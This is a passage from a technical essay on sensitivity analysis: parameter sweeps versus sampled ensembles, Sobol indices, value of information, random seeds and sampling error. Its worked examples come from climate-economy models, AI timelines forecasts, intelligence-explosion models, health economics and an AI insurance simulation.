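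The geometric mean also depends heavily on answers near zero, because a single answer of zero would make the whole mean zero. Bates changed answers of 0% to 1%. Changing them to 0.1% instead would have lowered the geometric mean by roughly 5% for each such answer and barely changed the ordinary mean.

The distribution is more useful when people can learn more about the risk before they decide. If the risk is probably either very low or very high, a policy designed for a risk of 18.7% may suit neither case. Bates recommends spending much more to find out which case applies and preparing a separate strategy for each. That advice is sound even if his 1.6% is the wrong figure to bet on.

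Critics can also object that a modeller could make the risk look as low as they like by adding more uncertain steps. Bates tested this by merging some steps to leave four. Very low risks became somewhat less common, but the geometric mean hardly changed. He was less able to test the assumption that only one AGI matters. If containing the first AGI doesn't guarantee containing the next, the chain leaves out some ways a catastrophe could happen.

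### A climate-economy model tested both ways

Climate economists have tested William Nordhaus's DICE model with both sweeps and sampled ensembles. DICE combines a model of the world economy with one of the climate. Its outputs include the social cost of carbon, the economic damage from emitting one more ton. In 2008, Nordhaus varied eight of its inputs one at a time, by one to six standard deviations. In *Uncertainty in Climate Change Modeling*, Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues (2014) compared his results with those from an ensemble that used the same eight distributions.

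These are some of the one-at-a-time results, with the carbon cost in dollars per ton and emissions in billions of tons of carbon a year:

| Standard deviations above the mean | Carbon cost, climate sensitivity moved | Carbon cost, productivity growth moved | Carbon cost, backstop price moved | Emissions in 2105, productivity growth moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.10 | 28.10 | 28.10 | 19.1 |
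| 1 | 38.07 | 36.07 | 28.10 | 31.0 |
| 2 | 46.44 | 48.08 | 28.10 | 50.2 |
| 3 | 53.49 | 51.21 | 28.10 | 78.2 |
| 4 | 59.47 | 54.68 | 28.10 | 103.9 |
| 5 | 64.59 | 58.52 | 28.10 | 65.2 |
| 6 | 69.03 | 62.80 | 28.11 | 24.6 |

Climate sensitivity, the warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, affects the carbon cost more than productivity growth does when the analyst moves each input by one standard deviation. Productivity growth has the larger effect at two standard deviations, and climate sensitivity does again from three onwards. The ranking therefore depends on how far the analyst moves the inputs.

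The last column shows how a test of the extremes can fail. Emissions rise more than fivefold and then fall back, so an analyst who tested only the mean and a value six standard deviations away would conclude that productivity growth hardly matters. But this reversal happens more than four standard deviations from the mean, where almost no random draws fall. In the ensemble, emissions on average rise steadily with productivity growth.

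When Anderson and colleagues analysed the ensemble, they found that the strongest interaction affecting the carbon cost was between productivity growth and the backstop price, which is the price of a technology that could replace all fossil fuels. A sweep would miss this interaction. Changing the backstop price alone has essentially no effect on the carbon cost, so an analyst relying on a sweep would see no reason to vary it further. Second-order indices, which measure the variance caused by pairs of inputs acting together, added up to 0.42 for the carbon cost and 0.61 for emissions.

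Both methods gave the same top three inputs for the carbon cost: climate sensitivity, productivity growth and the size of climate damages. Both also ranked productivity growth first for emissions. The sweep's errors were mainly on inputs that looked unimportant.

Nordhaus had chosen his eight inputs in advance, partly on the basis of earlier studies. *Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Modelling* (Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the paper, varies all of the model's inputs by up to 10% either way. The two with the most influence on the carbon cost, the elasticity of output with respect to capital and the exponent in the damage formula, were not among Nordhaus's eight. This is a good reason not to choose inputs by intuition, but it doesn't prove that those two are the most important uncertainties, because giving every input the same 10% range ignores how well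 economists know each one.

Reed (2012), in *Sobol's Method and the DICE Model*, reports a larger analysis with 31 inputs and more than eight million combinations. For the total cost of climate damage and emission cuts under a business-as-usual policy, the Sobol indices include:

| Input | First-order index | Total-order index |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent in the damage formula | 11% | 59% |
| Climate sensitivity | 8% | 46% |
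| Savings rate | 6% | 38% |
| Initial productivity growth | 4% | 31% |
| Population limit | 3% | 22% |
| Initial change in carbon intensity | 1% | 14% |

The six first-order indices add up to only 33% of the variance, and much of each input's influence comes from its interactions with others. For example, an analyst who looked only at the individual effect of carbon intensity would probably ignore it, but it contributes to 14% of the variance.

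The central run was also unrepresentative. Under a policy designed to keep carbon dioxide below twice its pre-industrial level, costs a century from now were 3.6% of consumption in the central run, while the median across the ensemble was 6.8%. Only 14% of the combinations cost less than the central run, and carbon dioxide exceeded the target in 45% of all combinations. Part of this gap arises because Reed took the emission cuts from a version of DICE that had optimised them for the central values, then kept them fixed as the inputs changed. A real government could adjust its policy as it learned more.

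The importance of an input also depends on the policy. The savings rate had a first-order index of 6% under business as usual but 34% under a policy limiting warming to 2°C. *Identifying parametric controls and dependencies in integrated assessment models* (Butler, Reed and colleagues, 2014), the published version of this research, found that the ranking of inputs also changed over time and with the measure of cost. *Solving stochastic climate-economy models* (2024) again found large gaps between the first-order and total-order indices of some inputs for emissions. In that model, though, carbon intensity had indices below 1% for every output, so a modeller could hold it constant with little loss of accuracy.

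## When a sweep tells you more than an ensemble

An ensemble covers the combinations of inputs that a sweep leaves out, but it requires a probability distribution for every uncertain input, which a sweep doesn't. Sometimes nobody can supply a distribution that others would accept, or a distribution makes no sense for the question. A sweep can then be more informative, especially if the analyst samples the other inputs while sweeping the disputed one.

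### Inputs that are better swept than sampled

The most common reason to sweep an input is that people disagree about it and share no distribution for it. Three forecasters at the AI Futures Project use the same model but choose their own inputs and weights. In August 2026, according to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, they gave these dates for an Automated Coder, assuming that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible:

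| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

When three forecasters disagree about an input, the analyst can sweep it so that each side can look up the result at its own value. Pooling their estimates into one distribution would produce a view that none of them holds, and a reader who disagreed with it couldn't tell which input to argue about.

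Economists have had a similar disagreement over AI and productivity. Two forecasts published in 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, used the same formula but reached very different conclusions. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that they differed because the economists chose different inputs. An ensemble drawn from both sets of inputs would obscure that disagreement, whereas replacing one forecast's inputs with the other's, one at a time, would show which inputs cause it.

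A sweep is also better when a guessed distribution determines the answer. When Jones widened his range for extinction risk, for example, mean optimal spending more than doubled. A reader who doesn't share his view of the risk learns little from either mean, but can use a curve of optimal spending against risk.

Some inputs are structural switches, which select between versions of a model. For example, a switch might set whether a trend is exponential or faster than exponential. Suppose one version predicts a milestone in 3 years and the other in 10. If the analyst gives each a probability of 50%, the mean is 6.5 years, which neither version predicts. It's more useful to report the two results separately so that readers can apply their own probabilities.

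If a policymaker controls an input, it is most useful to know what happens at each setting. In Jones's model, society chooses how much to spend, so he solves for the best share instead of sampling it. Tadepalli similarly suggests that a government could prevent an intelligence explosion by capping efficiency progress. The government would need to know how low to set the cap, and a probability distribution over its own decisions wouldn't help it choose.

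If one or two inputs dominate the result, a sweep can show most of what matters in a curve or a two-input map, in units that people can check against evidence. But an analyst may need an ensemble to identify those inputs first, because interactions can hide an input's influence from a one-at-a-time sweep.

### The growth terms in the AI 2027 model

One input to the timelines model behind *AI 2027* was both a structural switch and a matter of guesswork. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. They considered that the most likely year, although their medians were somewhat later. The timelines model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do the coding work of a leading AI company far faster and more cheaply than its best engineers.

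One version of the model extrapolated METR's time horizon, here the length of task an AI completes 80% of the time. The horizon started at 15 minutes in early 2025, and the central estimate was that its first doubling would take 4.5 months. Lifland, one of the modellers, thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten years of human work.

If every doubling takes 4.5 months, growth is exponential. The forecasters gave a probability of roughly 40% to 45% to a "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The second doubling then takes about 4.1 months, the third about 3.6, and so on. The total time for n doublings is

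t = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

However large n is, t can't exceed 45 months. At that point the horizon becomes infinite.

Ten years of work at 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, so the horizon has to double 16.3 times. The next table, which leaves out the rest of the model, shows how long those doublings take and how the answer changes if the starting horizon is much shorter.

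| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Exponential growth, months | Superexponential growth, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 15 seconds | 22.2 | 100 | 41 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 | 45 |

Under superexponential growth, an AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks in early 2025 would become a superhuman coder just eight months later than one that could manage 15-minute tasks.

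The forecasters also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research on the way to a superhuman coder, so they shortened the remaining time further by dividing it by a growing speedup factor.

The ensemble drew the first doubling time, the required horizon and the research speedup at random, but it kept the starting horizon at exactly 15 minutes and assumed that each doubling takes exactly 10% less time than the last. With the other inputs unchanged, the wait is 73 months if doublings don't get shorter, 51 months if each takes 5% less time, 37 months at 10% and 28 months at 15%. Because the ensemble never varied this percentage, its spread included none of that uncertainty, and more draws wouldn't have helped.

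### What critics found by changing one input

Peter Johnson, a critic of the model, reran the full simulation with different starting horizons. The most likely arrival date stayed around 2027 or 2028, even with a starting horizon of nanoseconds. He concluded that the two accelerating terms largely determined the headline date, whatever the other inputs. Superexponential draws made up 40% to 45% of the ensemble, and almost all of them gave early arrival dates, so they determined the ensemble's dates up to about the median. Johnson thought the forecasters should have published tests like this one and stated such a decisive assumption prominently rather than in an appendix.

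The forecasters first replied that the results did respond to the starting horizon, since the medians in Johnson's graph ranged from 2027 to 2035. They expected the most likely date to stay early because growth in computing power and research staff would probably slow around 2029. They later agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the horizon started very low. They explained that the 10% shortening was a judgement about AI systems with a horizon of about 15 minutes, and that they would have thought rapid superexponential growth much less likely from a lower starting point.

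They still defended superexponential growth itself. They argued that if AI will eventually outperform humans on tasks of any length, the horizon must at some point become infinite, which an exponential trend never does.

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, objected that this doesn't justify the particular curve they used. Many curves grow faster than an exponential, and a recent speedup in the data is weak evidence for one in which each doubling takes exactly 10% less time. The forecasters had also argued that AI companies now release models sooner after training them, which they took to favour a superexponential trend. titotal pointed out that this would make progress look faster than it was, because older models had existed for longer before their release dates. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

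Johnson's sweep is useful because it exposed a mistake in the model's structure. A forecast extrapolated from current ability should change a lot when that ability falls by a factor of 60 billion, and this one didn't. The ensemble didn't reveal the problem because it used only one starting horizon, at which its results looked reasonable. The starting horizon isn't a crux, since nobody thinks AI systems had a horizon of 15 nanoseconds in 2025. The 10% shortening is a crux, because values from 0 to 15% are all defensible and moving across that range changes the wait by almost four years.

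*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that correcting the problems titotal and Johnson had identified moved the model's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's inputs. The forecasters called the change substantial but rejected most of titotal's criticisms, including the judgement that the model was bad.

### The December 2025 rebuild and later forecasts

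The group then published a new model, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. With median inputs, it predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031. The older model had given January 2027 with superexponential growth and September 2028 with exponential growth, so the new date was about three to five years later.

The group attributed about two years of the larger gap to a smaller effect of AI on research before a superhuman coder arrives, partly because the old model hadn't properly accounted for diminishing returns to research. Counting the computing power that experiments need added about a year. Another year came from slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and the last from new estimates of other inputs. About three of the five years therefore came from changes to the equations, which neither a sweep nor an ensemble of the old inputs would have produced.

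The new model has 33 inputs. The group published a basic sensitivity analysis with it and gave the most influential inputs the five main sliders on the model's website. The model is still very sensitive to how quickly the horizon's doublings get easier. That input alone can move the arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Kokotajlo tried two changes with his own inputs:

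| Growth of the time horizon | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Superexponential (Kokotajlo's choice) | 2029 |
| Exponential | 2034 |
| Exponential, with the recent doubling time of about four months | 2030 |

Someone who rejects superexponential growth therefore expects a date five years later, but only if they also don't expect the recent doubling time to continue. With Lifland's inputs, the ensemble had a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. That spread shows how uncertain he was, but not which assumptions caused the uncertainty or how they interact.

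The forecasts moved earlier again during 2026. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and by August he had moved it to November 2027.

The largest change came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had therefore sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

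All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress substantially. The term means roughly an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

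The group is again forecasting 2027, though for a more advanced milestone than a superhuman coder. This doesn't support the original curve, because the new forecasts rely mainly on an estimate of how fast AI is progressing now, while the old date depended heavily on an assumed 10% shortening. The August ensembles also show that sampling many inputs doesn't guarantee a wide enough range of outcomes, since they gave less than a 4% chance to something that METR's estimate suggests had happened by November.

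### Sweeping one input and sampling the rest

An analyst can combine the two methods in a conditional ensemble, which sweeps the disputed input and samples the rest. The disputed input then doesn't need a distribution. If it is correlated with other inputs, the analyst should sample those from distributions conditional on each value in the sweep.

Tadepalli's efficiency condition for an intelligence explosion is simple enough to work out by hand. The condition holds when efficiency growth, g_ν, exceeds research input growth, g_R, which he draws from a log-uniform distribution between 0.64 and 1.15 a year. For any value of g_ν in that range, the share of draws in which the condition holds is

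ln(g_ν / 0.64) / ln(1.15 / 0.64).

For an explosion, the capability condition must hold too. The last column below combines the two, using approximate calculations from his published distributions.

| Efficiency growth, g_ν | Draws meeting the efficiency condition | Draws with an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 or less | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 27% | 25% |
| 0.86 | 50% | 46% |
| 0.92 | 62% | 56% |
| 1.00 | 76% | 67% |
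| 1.15 or more | 100% | 85% |

An ordinary sweep with g_R at its central value shows only that an explosion occurs above a switching value of 0.86. The conditional ensemble replaces this sudden switch with a gradual rise between 0.64 and 1.15. Outside this interval, uncertainty about research input growth can't affect the efficiency condition.

Tadepalli reports a coarser version of the same result. He sorts the draws of his ordinary ensemble into fifths by efficiency growth. The share of explosions rises from 0% in the slowest fifth to 85% in the fastest. Almost all of the slowest fifth lies below 0.64, so the efficiency condition fails. All of the fastest fifth lies above 1.15, so only the capability condition can prevent an explosion, as it does in about 15% of those draws. Sorting the draws needs no extra runs, but the groups depend on the original distribution and each covers a range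 of values.

Readers can use the table without accepting Tadepalli's distribution for efficiency growth. He combines four published estimates, and the share of draws with an explosion is about 85% at 1.17, 66% at 0.99, 56% at 0.92 and zero at 0.09. His overall figure of 49% averages across efficiency growth rates and doesn't match the result at any of the four.

The table also helps set the cap on efficiency progress. At Tadepalli's central values, lowering efficiency returns by about 6% reduces efficiency growth from 0.92 to about 0.86, which is enough to rule out an explosion. But in about half the draws, research inputs grow more slowly than 0.86, so the efficiency condition still holds. To rule out an explosion in every draw, a regulator that couldn't measure research input growth would have to hold efficiency growth to 0.64, a cut of about 30%. A regulator that could measure it could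 adjust the cap to match.

In a METR note, Thomas Kwa applies the method to AI timelines. His model has eight inputs and leaves out time horizon, because he thinks it is too poorly defined to show how superexponential its growth is. When he samples all the inputs, the median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is in 2032. He then sweeps one input at a time, sampling the rest, and plots the median date.

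Two inputs matter most. One is β, which measures how quickly software improvements get harder to find. Setting β to 0.9, near the top of its range of 0.3 to 1, moves the median to 2034. The other is the slowness of automation, 1/v. Effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(1/v) to raise the automated share of research from 50% to 73%. The median reaches 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6, which means that factor is about 37 or more.

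Kwa concludes that a date after 2036 would require both high β and slow automation. That may be too strong, because his range for 1/v goes up to 4.2 and, in his analysis, slow automation alone can move the median into 2036. Still, someone who expects a later date can see which two claims to defend. Kwa also finds that the relative importance of labour and computing power in research has little effect, because both grow quickly in his model.

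The November 2026 forecasts use a related method that conditions on an output. Lifland and colleagues kept the AI Futures Model's input distributions but selected only the simulated histories in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in these histories is February 2027. Also requiring the histories to match a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 moves the forecast later.

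Filtering lets the analyst use new evidence without choosing new inputs by hand. But when the evidence was very unlikely under the original ensemble, the surviving histories come from the tails of the input distributions, where the modellers' guesses are probably least reliable. Filtering also can't correct a faulty equation. Lifland and colleagues treat the February date as one estimate among several. Their simple linear extrapolation of AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, depending on whether they include uncertainty in the extrapolation's inputs.

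### The same debate in health economics

Health economists have long debated how to test models that inform spending decisions. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments are worth their cost. Companies that want the health service to pay for a drug submit a model of its costs and benefits. NICE generally asks them for a probabilistic analysis, which samples the uncertain inputs together.

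One reason is that NICE needs expected costs and benefits, and running a nonlinear model with every input at its mean doesn't give them. Suppose a one-off treatment costs £240,000 and saves patients who would otherwise die within days. Treated patients then die at a constant annual rate, which is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, and their average survival in years is one divided by that rate. At the mean rate of 10%, average survival is 10 years. If the health service values a year of life at £20,000, the benefit is £200,000 and the treatment looks too expensive. But average survival is 20 years at the 5% rate and 6.7 years at the 15% rate, so expected survival is 13.3 years. The expected benefit is about £267,000, so the treatment is worth buying.

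An ordinary one-way sweep has the same fault, because it holds all the other inputs at their central values. McCabe and colleagues (2020), in *One-Way Sensitivity Analysis for Probabilistic Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, argue that such a sweep gives decision makers biased and incomplete information. The information is incomplete because the sweep doesn't show how likely each value of the input is. But they recognise that decision makers still want to know what happens when a particular input changes.

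Their solution is a probabilistic one-way analysis. For each value of the chosen input, they calculate the treatment's expected net benefit, which is the value of the health gained minus the extra cost, averaged over the uncertainty in the other inputs. They present this together with the probability of each value. The net benefit calculation is a conditional ensemble, and the probabilities require a distribution for the input being swept.

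NICE's preference for sampling every input suits drug models better than most AI risk models. Clinical trials supply evidence for many of a drug model's inputs, and a single committee has to reach one decision. AI forecasting may have no trial data and no committee, only people with different views. But ordinary sweeps are biased in both fields, so it is worth averaging over the other inputs, as McCabe and colleagues do, even when nobody can agree on a distribution for the disputed one.

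### When learning an input is worth paying for

Health economists also ask whether to do more research before making a decision. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the expected gain from learning one input exactly before choosing:

EVPPI(xᵢ) = E[max_d E(U(d) | xᵢ)] − max_d E(U(d)).

Here d is an option and U(d) is its payoff, which depends on the uncertain inputs. The first term is the expected payoff if the decision maker learns xᵢ and then picks the best option for that value. The last term is the expected payoff of the best option under current knowledge. EVPPI is never negative, and it is zero if the same option is best at every possible value of xᵢ. It is also an upper limit on the value of studying xᵢ alone, since no real study gives perfect information.

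Tadepalli ranks efficiency progress as the most valuable input to measure, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict an explosion. But the value of measuring an input also depends, for a decision maker, on the options available and what they cost.

Suppose a government can impose a cap that would certainly prevent an explosion, and that it regards an explosion as a harm of size 1. For illustration, treat the shares of Tadepalli's draws as probabilities, which he warns against doing in earnest. Without more information, the chance of an explosion is 49%, so the government should impose the cap if it costs less than 0.49. The value of learning efficiency growth before deciding depends on that cost:

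| Cost of the cap | Best choice now | EVPPI of efficiency growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Cap | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | Cap | 0.08 |
| 0.49 | Almost equal | 0.15 |
| 0.70 | No cap | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | No cap | 0 |

Efficiency growth has a first-order Sobol index of 0.45 in every row, because the index doesn't depend on the cost of the cap. But when the cap costs 0.90, knowing the rate of efficiency growth is worthless. The government would impose the cap only if the chance of an explosion were above 90%, and even the fastest efficiency growth raises that chance to only about 85%. When the cap costs 0.05, the government could use the information to skip the cap in about a fifth of cases, but it would save only 0.05 each time.

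When the cap costs 0.30, the information is worth more because it could change the decision. If efficiency growth is below about 0.77, the chance of an explosion drops below 30%, and the government would save the cost of the cap by not imposing it. This threshold is a switching value for the decision, with the other inputs sampled.

Learning an input can be useful in combination with others even if it is useless alone. If the government could learn all six of Tadepalli's inputs, it would know whether an explosion was coming. If a cap carried a loss of 0.90, the government would gain 0.10 in the 49% of cases with an explosion, so the information would be worth about 0.05. A government facing that choice should therefore fund a study of efficiency growth only if it also expects to learn more about capability.

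## Fixing the random seed and reporting sampling error

Tadepalli's model gives an intelligence explosion in 49% of 200,000 draws, but another random seed would give a slightly different percentage. Anyone who publishes an ensemble should report how large that difference could be and let readers repeat the same draws.

### From a seed to a set of draws

A pseudorandom generator is a formula that turns one number into the next. A toy version is

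next x = remainder of (5x + 3) / 16.

Starting from a seed of 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11 and so on. Dividing each by 16 gives numbers between 0 and 1 (0.375, 0.0625, 0.5, 0.6875). The program then converts each number u into an input value. Tadepalli's research input growth, for example, is log-uniform between 0.64 and 1.15, so the program would compute 0.64 × (1.15 / 0.64)^u. The first three numbers become 0.80, 0.66 and 0.86. None of this involves chance, so the same seed always gives the same sequence.

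The toy generator starts repeating itself after 16 steps. Real generators have a far larger internal state, such as the Mersenne Twister's 624 32-bit integers. The NumPy guide *Parallel Random Number Generation* explains that NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, scrambles the seed to fill this state. As a result, neighbouring seeds such as 12345 and 12346 give unrelated sequences.

A sweep of a stochastic simulation needs a fixed random seed, because two runs with identical inputs can give different outputs. When the analyst changes an input and the output moves, the cause could be the input or chance. A conditional ensemble has the same problem, since the analyst samples the other inputs at each step of the sweep. A closed-form model needs no seed because it makes no random draws. Jones's equation, for example, gives optimal spending of 15.8% of GDP at the central values every time.

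### What a fixed seed is good for

An unusually well-documented use of seeds comes from outside AI risk, in Eslamimehr's (2026) *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises*. Its model estimates what a company would lose if a court ordered it to stop using a software component, for instance during a patent dispute. Eslamimehr applies it to a bank, a mobile operator and an airline, with 200,000 draws for each way the company could respond. Seed 20261019 determines the uncertain parameters, 20261020 determines random events such as outages, and 7 determines the Sobol analysis.

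With these seeds, anyone who reruns the code on the same library versions gets identical tables. If one draw in 200,000 gives an absurd loss, the programmer can recreate that draw and step through it. After tidying the code, the programmer can rerun it and treat any changed digit as a sign of a mistake. An auditor can trace an extreme loss to its causes, because the program can report the length of the court order and every outage for any draw. Separate seeds also let a reader redraw the outages while keeping the parameters.

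Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable without making it more accurate, so an ensemble of 100 draws gives the same poor estimate every time. The bond recommended in Eslamimehr's model, which would protect the bank if the court order proves wrongful, is $662.7 million. The paper describes such figures as stable to the first decimal, which is true only if the seed stays the same. The published percentiles imply that a new seed would typically move the figure by about $1 million.

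A fixed seed also doesn't show that a model's assumptions are correct. Eslamimehr's three companies are synthetic, with parameters taken from public benchmarks or the author's judgement. Rerunning the simulation with the same seed reproduces the bank's expected loss of $463.8 million to the last digit, but this isn't evidence that a real bank would lose that much. Similarly, a fixed seed would have reproduced the early dates of the AI 2027 timelines model without testing the growth assumption behind them.

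### How large the sampling error is

Suppose an event happens in a share p of all possible draws. As with Tadepalli's yes-or-no output, the variance of a single draw is p(1 − p). Averaging N independent draws divides the variance by N, so the standard error of the estimated share is

√(p(1 − p) / N).

| True share | Draws | Standard error, percentage points | Relative to the share |
|---|---|---|---|
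| 49% | 10,000 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 49% | 200,000 | 0.11 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.032 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 0.007 | 7% |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so Tadepalli's 49% is within about 0.2 percentage points of the value that his own distributions imply.

Rare events are much harder to estimate. If an event occurs in 0.1% of draws on average, an analyst who makes 10,000 draws should expect to see it ten times, but about 15% of seeds would give five or fewer, or 15 or more. If the event never appears in N draws, its true share could still be as high as about 3/N, or 0.03% for 10,000 draws, because at that share there is a 5% chance of seeing none. This matters for models of catastrophe, where the rare draws may be the ones people care about most.

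The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the output divided by √N. The bank's losses have a standard deviation of $228.5 million, which gives a standard error of about $0.5 million and a 95% interval for the average from $462.8 million to $464.8 million. Readers can easily mistake this interval for the range of likely losses, which is far wider. The middle 90% of draws run from $212.8 million to $870.2 million. More draws would narrow the interval for the average but not the range of likely losses.

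The analyst can find the error of a percentile by sorting the draws and counting. Of 200,000 draws, about 198,000 should fall below the true 99th percentile, with a standard deviation of about 44. The 95% interval runs from roughly the 197,913th smallest loss to the 198,087th. For the bank, that is $1,215.7 million to $1,236.7 million, or about 0.9% either way. Eslamimehr writes that the error is below 0.5% for every reported statistic, which is true of the averages but not of this percentile.

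### Choosing the number of draws

Solving the formula for N gives

N = p(1 − p) / e²,

where e is the standard error the analyst is willing to accept. For a share near 50%, a standard error of half a point takes 10,000 draws and a tenth of a point takes 250,000. Halving the error always takes four times as many draws. For a rare event, it makes more sense to set a relative error r, and then N is about 1 / (p × r²). Estimating a 0.1% share to within 10% takes about 100,000 draws. If p is unknown, a pilot run of a thousand draws usually gives a good enough guess, unless the event is rare.

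How small the sampling error needs to be depends on how close the result is to the threshold in the conclusion. Suppose a paper concludes that an explosion happens in fewer than half of draws, and the true share is 49%. With 10,000 draws, about one seed in 44 would put the share above 50% and reverse the conclusion. With 200,000 draws, the true share is about nine standard errors below 50%, so sampling error is very unlikely to reverse the conclusion, though wrong assumptions still could.

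Calculating the sampling error is a safer way to decide when to stop sampling than plotting the running average and waiting for the line to flatten, as some modellers do. The plot can mislead because a running average always flattens as each new draw carries less weight. In Eslamimehr's plot, the bank's mean and 95th percentile settle after about 20,000 draws. At 20,000 draws, the bank's 95% interval is still about 0.7% either way, compared with 0.2% at 200,000.

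Running the whole ensemble with several seeds, perhaps ten, is also worthwhile. The results should differ by about as much as the formula predicts. If they differ by much more, a few very large values may dominate the average, or the draws may not be independent. Repeating the analysis is also a simple way to find the error of a Sobol index, for which there is no formula as short as the one for a share. Eslamimehr's indices have 95% intervals of up to ±0.03, and the paper sensibly warns against ranking groups of inputs whose indices are below 0.05.

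### Comparing two settings with the same draws

Analysts often care more about a difference than about either result alone. Suppose 49% of draws give an explosion without a policy and 47% give one with it. Call the two estimated shares A and B. The variance of their difference is the average squared distance of A − B from its mean, and expanding the square gives

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

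If the analyst makes 10,000 independent draws for each setting, the covariance is zero and the variance of the difference is (0.2499 + 0.2491) / 10,000. The standard error is then about 0.7 points, which is large relative to a difference of 2 points.

Now suppose the analyst uses the same 10,000 draws for both settings (common random numbers), and the policy changes the outcome in only 2% of them, always from an explosion to none. Every draw with an explosion under the policy also has one without it, so the covariance is (0.47 − 0.49 × 0.47) / 10,000, or 0.2397 / 10,000. The variance of the difference falls to

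(0.2499 + 0.2491 − 0.4794) / 10,000 = 0.0196 / 10,000,

and the standard error to 0.14 points. Getting the same accuracy from separate draws would take about 255,000 of them for each setting.

The gain is larger when fewer outcomes change. If the policy prevents an explosion in 4% of draws and causes an explosion in 2%, the difference is still 2 points, but its standard error is 0.24 points. Reusing draws can even increase the error if the draws that give a high output at one setting tend to give a low output at the other, because the covariance is then negative. The analyst should therefore calculate the error from the paired differences.

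Eslamimehr compares a company's possible responses in this way. For example, when the mobile operator's charging system is unreachable, it can keep serving customers for free or cut them off. If the operator otherwise just waits for the court order to end, its expected loss is $623.5 million with free service and $624.4 million with a cutoff. With separate draws, the standard error of the difference would be about $0.9 million, as large as the difference.

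Common random numbers also make the curve from a conditional ensemble smoother, because every point uses the same draws. However, the points then share much of their sampling error, so the whole curve can be too high or too low, and its smoothness doesn't show how accurate it is.

### An insurance simulation with three seeds

One run of an agent-based model can take hours and produces only one outcome, so analysts often use few seeds. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulates 300 firms over 300 days. A language model, Qwen3-8B, decides whether each firm uses AI and whether it insures against losses from AI failures. The team runs the market once with insurance available and once without, using the same seed, firms and AI failures in both runs.

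Across three seeds, insurance raises the final share of firms using AI from 75.0% to 84.4% on average. The gap is 5.92 percentage points with seed 42, 13.38 with seed 77 and 8.93 with seed 202. The mean gap of 9.41 points has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which with only three seeds gives a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 18.7 points. Insurance probably raises AI use in this model, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The interval may also be too narrow, because all three seeds use the same 300 firms and, it appears, the same record of AI failures.

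Yuan and colleagues then test seven inputs by moving each one down and up, always with seed 42. They justify the single seed by pointing out that the main experiment already covers variation between seeds. These are the gaps in AI use, in percentage points:

| Input | Lower value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from AI | 10.91 | 8.89 |
| Severity of AI losses | 11.54 | 6.24 |
| Price of insurance | 7.15 | 6.76 |
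| Protection that insurance gives | 6.87 | 3.85 |
| Density of the firms' network | 12.59 | 12.21 |
| Sensitivity to panic | 8.20 | 8.28 |
| Persistence of memory | 7.80 | 9.24 |

The gap is positive in all 14 tests, which supports the conclusion that insurance raises AI use. But the tests share one seed, one set of firms and one set of failures, so they aren't independent.

The table also can't show which input matters most. With seed 42 and every input at its central value, the gap is 5.92. For six of the seven inputs, both the lower and the higher value give a larger gap. A denser network and a sparser one, for example, each seem to double the effect of insurance. This is probably because the central run came out low by chance and almost any change to the model reshuffles the firms' decisions. Six inputs are unlikely to all have their central values near a low point. The 14 gaps have a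 standard deviation of 2.5 points, compared with 3.8 for the three seeds, so chance could account for all the differences among the 14 gaps.

Reusing the seed helped less here than in the policy example because the firms influence each other. If one firm adopts AI a few days earlier in one run, its neighbours see that and may change their own decisions, so the two runs diverge. To rank the inputs, the team would have to repeat the tests with more seeds. If the gaps vary between seeds as much as they did across the first three, the team would need about 14 seeds per setting to reduce the standard error to one point. That would take a lot of computation, since the six main runs alone needed more than 260,000 decisions from the language model.

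### Choosing a favourable seed

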